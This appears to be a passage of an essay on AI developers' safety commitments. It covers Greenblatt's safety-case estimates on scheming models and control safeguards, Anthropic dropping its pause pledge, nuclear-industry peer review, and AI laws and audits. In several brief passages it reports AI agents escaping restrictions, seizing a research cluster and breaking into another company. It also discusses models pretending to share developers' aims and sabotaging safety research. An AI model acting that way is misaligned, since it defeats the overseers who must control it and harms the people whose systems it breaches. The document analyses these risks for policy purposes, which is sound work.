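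OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed the incidents Robinson cites, so his essay is valuable mainly as testimony from someone who saw how OpenAI prepared its safety reports. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, made a similar criticism of its safety culture when he resigned in May 2024. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in September 2026 that neither was acting responsibly. Employees who are satisfied rarely write resignation essays, so these accounts can't show what most staff think, but they make it harder to attribute the problem to one unhappy employee or one company.

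Robinson felt he should have stayed to press for change but thought the pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. In his essay, he put culture ahead of new laws. Talking Points Memo reports that he later argued in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that government regulation is also necessary.

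### Safety cases on a short deadline

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing "high-assurance" safety cases for AI systems that outperform the best human experts at virtually all work a person can do remotely, if they build such systems within four years. He means a thorough, auditable argument that the company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime is below about 0.25%.

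Greenblatt first argues that a company can't promise its model will do no harm if someone else might steal and run it. He thinks the company would need the highest of RAND's five security levels, which means withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable governments. He doubts that any company can reach that level in four years without crippling its productivity.

The company must also rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Greenblatt sees about a 15% chance that the evidence will be favourable enough for him to put the probability of scheming as low as 3%. Safeguards that work even against a scheming model might provide the further, roughly twelvefold reduction needed to reach 0.25%, but he sees about a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction is infeasible at an acceptable cost. Multiplying 15% by the remaining 60%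 gives a 9% chance of both the favourable evidence and a feasible tenfold reduction, and the company would still have to deal with theft.

Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. Greenblatt optimistically guesses that AI would triple the rate of research for one year and multiply it by ten for another. Those two years would produce 13 years' worth of research, a gain of 11 years, which he halves to allow for delays. Most of the gain would come from the tenfold systems, but the company would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

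The last step depends on whether developers are willing to pause. A company that couldn't make the case would have to pause for many years, and would no longer be a frontier developer. Greenblatt doesn't expect any company to pause alone. He wouldn't want the more careful ones to, because he thinks they can use their models to reduce the risk from the others. He also thinks governments are unlikely to impose a pause on everyone in time.

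Greenblatt acknowledges that the figures for scheming are the least certain. They depend heavily on how likely someone thought scheming was before seeing any evidence. Someone whose final estimate was 1% instead of 3% would need only a fourfold reduction, which he thinks is about 75% likely to be feasible. Optimists and pessimists could therefore disagree, given the same evidence, about whether a safety case was possible. That is a problem because a safety case is supposed to convince a sceptical reviewer.

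The premise about theft describes present security well, given that OpenAI's own agents took control of a cluster in its research network in July 2026. It is less clear that theft matters so much. Greenblatt accepts that a foreign government stealing a model wouldn't be an existential catastrophe in itself, and that a thief gains little if it could train a similar model just as quickly and cheaply.

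To support his argument, he wrote that few companies had officially said it might ever be good to slow down for safety, but several have now said so. OpenAI has also started to require safety cases. Neither change refutes his prediction that companies wouldn't meet a particular standard of proof. However, his argument no longer applies if such systems take much longer than four years to build.

### What Anthropic stopped promising

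When Greenblatt wrote, many people believed, with reason, that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptably low. GovAI explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, and an appendix covers its commitments in relation to competitors. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over them.

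Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development was that pausing while competitors continued could make the world less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's policy as warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" while responsible ones lost the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense with "competitors blazing ahead".

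Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he wrote that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. A company that has to halt when its model crosses a threshold has a motive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Staff may also spend months meeting the letter of an old requirement while a newer danger goes unexamined.

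Karnofsky concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on his essay reported that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the Responsible Scaling Policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the promises Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

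Anthropic's reasoning may be right for Anthropic, but any company that believes it is safer than its rivals can use it. Suppose three companies each believe that their own models carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that the risk would rise to 8% if they stopped and a rival took their place. Each has a reason to continue, even if all three would prefer that everyone stopped. This can happen without any of them being reckless or dishonest, if they can't rely on each other to stop.

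The new policy did add some outside checks. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The reviews make Anthropic's judgement easier to challenge, but they don't replace the promise to stop.

### Delays that did happen

AI developers have sometimes delayed releases despite competition. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, after extensive safety work. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed it by a few months at most.

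In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped parts of its frontier training and gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions set it back while its rivals kept working, and they are good evidence that companies will sometimes slow down. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

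But the training pauses lasted days or weeks, and Greenblatt was writing about years. OpenAI also made them after its own agents had broken into another company or escaped their restrictions, when carrying on would have been hard to defend. Stopping for eleven days after such a failure is weak evidence that a company would stop for two years because of an argument about a model that had so far behaved well.

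In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies slow down together. He wanted independent evaluators to be embedded in the companies with standing access, developers to agree on common standards, and governments to coordinate internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work.

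OpenAI has since invited in staff from Apollo Research for four months and from Transluce for six weeks. Outsiders working inside a company can ask for more documents when something looks odd, which readers of a published report can't do. They could also notice the sort of hurry Robinson described. However, the company can decline to invite evaluators back, so those who want to return have a reason to soften their criticism. Standing access would reduce that problem only if the company couldn't easily end it.

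### What holds other industries to their practices

Governments solve part of the problem with licences. An airline that skips maintenance to save money can lose its licence, so its competitors don't have to skip maintenance to keep up. When a rule binds every company, none can use the excuse that being careful would only lose it the market to a less careful competitor.

Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, prefers this approach for AI. Tom's Hardware reports that he called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents, and said that unsafe labs should be shut down. Nvidia sells most AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown, which is a reason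 to treat his view with caution but doesn't make it wrong. Liability probably does encourage companies to prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. It works badly when the damages would exceed what a company owns, because the company can't pay the excess, and no court could award damages after human extinction.

Aviation also has investigators who are independent of the airline and the regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and question witnesses, but it can't fine anyone, and American law keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages. People therefore have less to fear from telling it the truth. AI has no such body. When outsiders examined the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had invited them and chose the period they studied.

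### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry has made peer pressure work unusually well, though it sounds like the weakest of these forces. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

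About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. Over around two weeks, the team observes operators in the control room and on a simulator, follows maintenance crews, checks radiation protection and training, and asks how managers deal with problems. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It also studies mishaps across the industry and tells every plant what to learn from them.

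The grades are confidential, but the chief executives see how their plants compare when they meet each year. A bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of the few dozen peers whose respect matters most to them. It also raises the plant's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the owners knew that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Federal law adds to their shared risk by requiring every reactor owner to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor, if the costs of an accident exceed the plant's own insurance.

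Peer pressure had little effect at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, until the regulator stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner's board that management had failed, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

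American reactors became much more reliable under this arrangement. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, since the regulator also became stricter and owners earned more when their plants kept running. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that both INPO and the regulator had missed. Leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

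AI developers share only some of the conditions that make INPO effective:

| What helps INPO | The position in AI |
|---|---|
| A regulator can shut a plant | American developers need no licence to train or run a model |
| A mutual insurer charges badly graded plants more | Developers have no common insurer |
| One plant's accident hurts every owner | A disaster would hurt every developer, but a smaller failure may send customers to a rival |
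| Power companies rarely compete for the same customers | Developers compete intensely for customers and staff |
| Experts broadly agree on how to run a reactor well | Experts disagree about what would make a powerful model safe |
| The industry has few members | Few companies build frontier models |

Judging by Peach Bottom, the lack of a regulator is the most important difference between AI and nuclear power. Competition is harder to address, because governments could create a regulator but would be unlikely to want to give AI companies regional monopolies like those of nuclear utilities. Competition makes companies reluctant to show rivals their mistakes, and an agreement between them to slow down might break competition law. An AI version of INPO could still start by inspecting things that wouldn't teach a rival how to build a better model, such as whether alarms reach someone who can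 act on them.

### What binds developers now

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

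That is enough to get a board's attention. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

According to GovAI, the companies' own policies helped to shape laws in California and New York as well as in Europe. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can change what the framework requires by publishing a new version and explaining why. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

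California's legislators removed an audit requirement from their bill before they passed it. Illinois has since adopted an audit law. Its effect will depend on whether auditors can see what happens inside a company and on what the state does when they find problems.

No comparable federal law exists. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on policing themselves. According to The Straits Times, they committed to internal controls on their AI systems and to bringing in outside analysts. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It resembles INPO but lacks the backing of a regulator or an insurer. The president who sponsored it strongly opposes government regulation of AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

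A White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days from early October to recommend what the federal government should be responsible for. If it recommends binding rules, the accord may prove to be a first step. Otherwise, a company that breaks its promises will face bad publicity and whatever action the states and Europe can take.

### What an audit could add

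Miles Brundage, who disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-2, now runs an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he and his colleagues published in January 2026, proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims using secure access to information that the companies don't publish. The auditors would examine the company as well as its models, so they could look at how it uses AI internally and who can overrule a launch date.

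The paper sets out four assurance levels to show how much trust an audit deserves. Without them, "independently audited" could mean a week of interviews or a year of unrestricted access. At the lowest level, auditors work for a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and his colleagues want the first level to become normal for frontier developers and the second to follow soon for the leading ones. The highest levels need technology that doesn't exist yet.

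Audits can easily become superficial. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning about $52 million a year from the company, roughly half for consulting. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and restricting the other work they could do for clients. AI auditing has no equivalent board. If developers choose and pay their auditors, lenient auditors will tend to get more work.

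Another fair objection is that the cost falls hardest on small developers. A $5 million audit takes 0.01% of revenue from a company with $50 billion a year and 10% from one with $50 million. Legislators can exempt developers below some level of computing power or revenue, and California already applies its heaviest duties only to large developers. Such an exemption is safe as long as only large companies can build dangerous models, so legislators would have to revise it as training gets cheaper.

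In discussing safety cases, Greenblatt sees little value in tests that could reassure people but wouldn't change anyone's plans if they revealed danger. An audit has the same weakness if the company is free to launch on schedule after a damning report.

Even an honest auditor with full access can't certify more than the science supports, and the existing tests measure the same things no matter who runs them. Auditors can settle simpler questions, such as how long it takes to stop a training run. They could have tested this in early September by ordering OpenAI to stop one of its runs and timing it.
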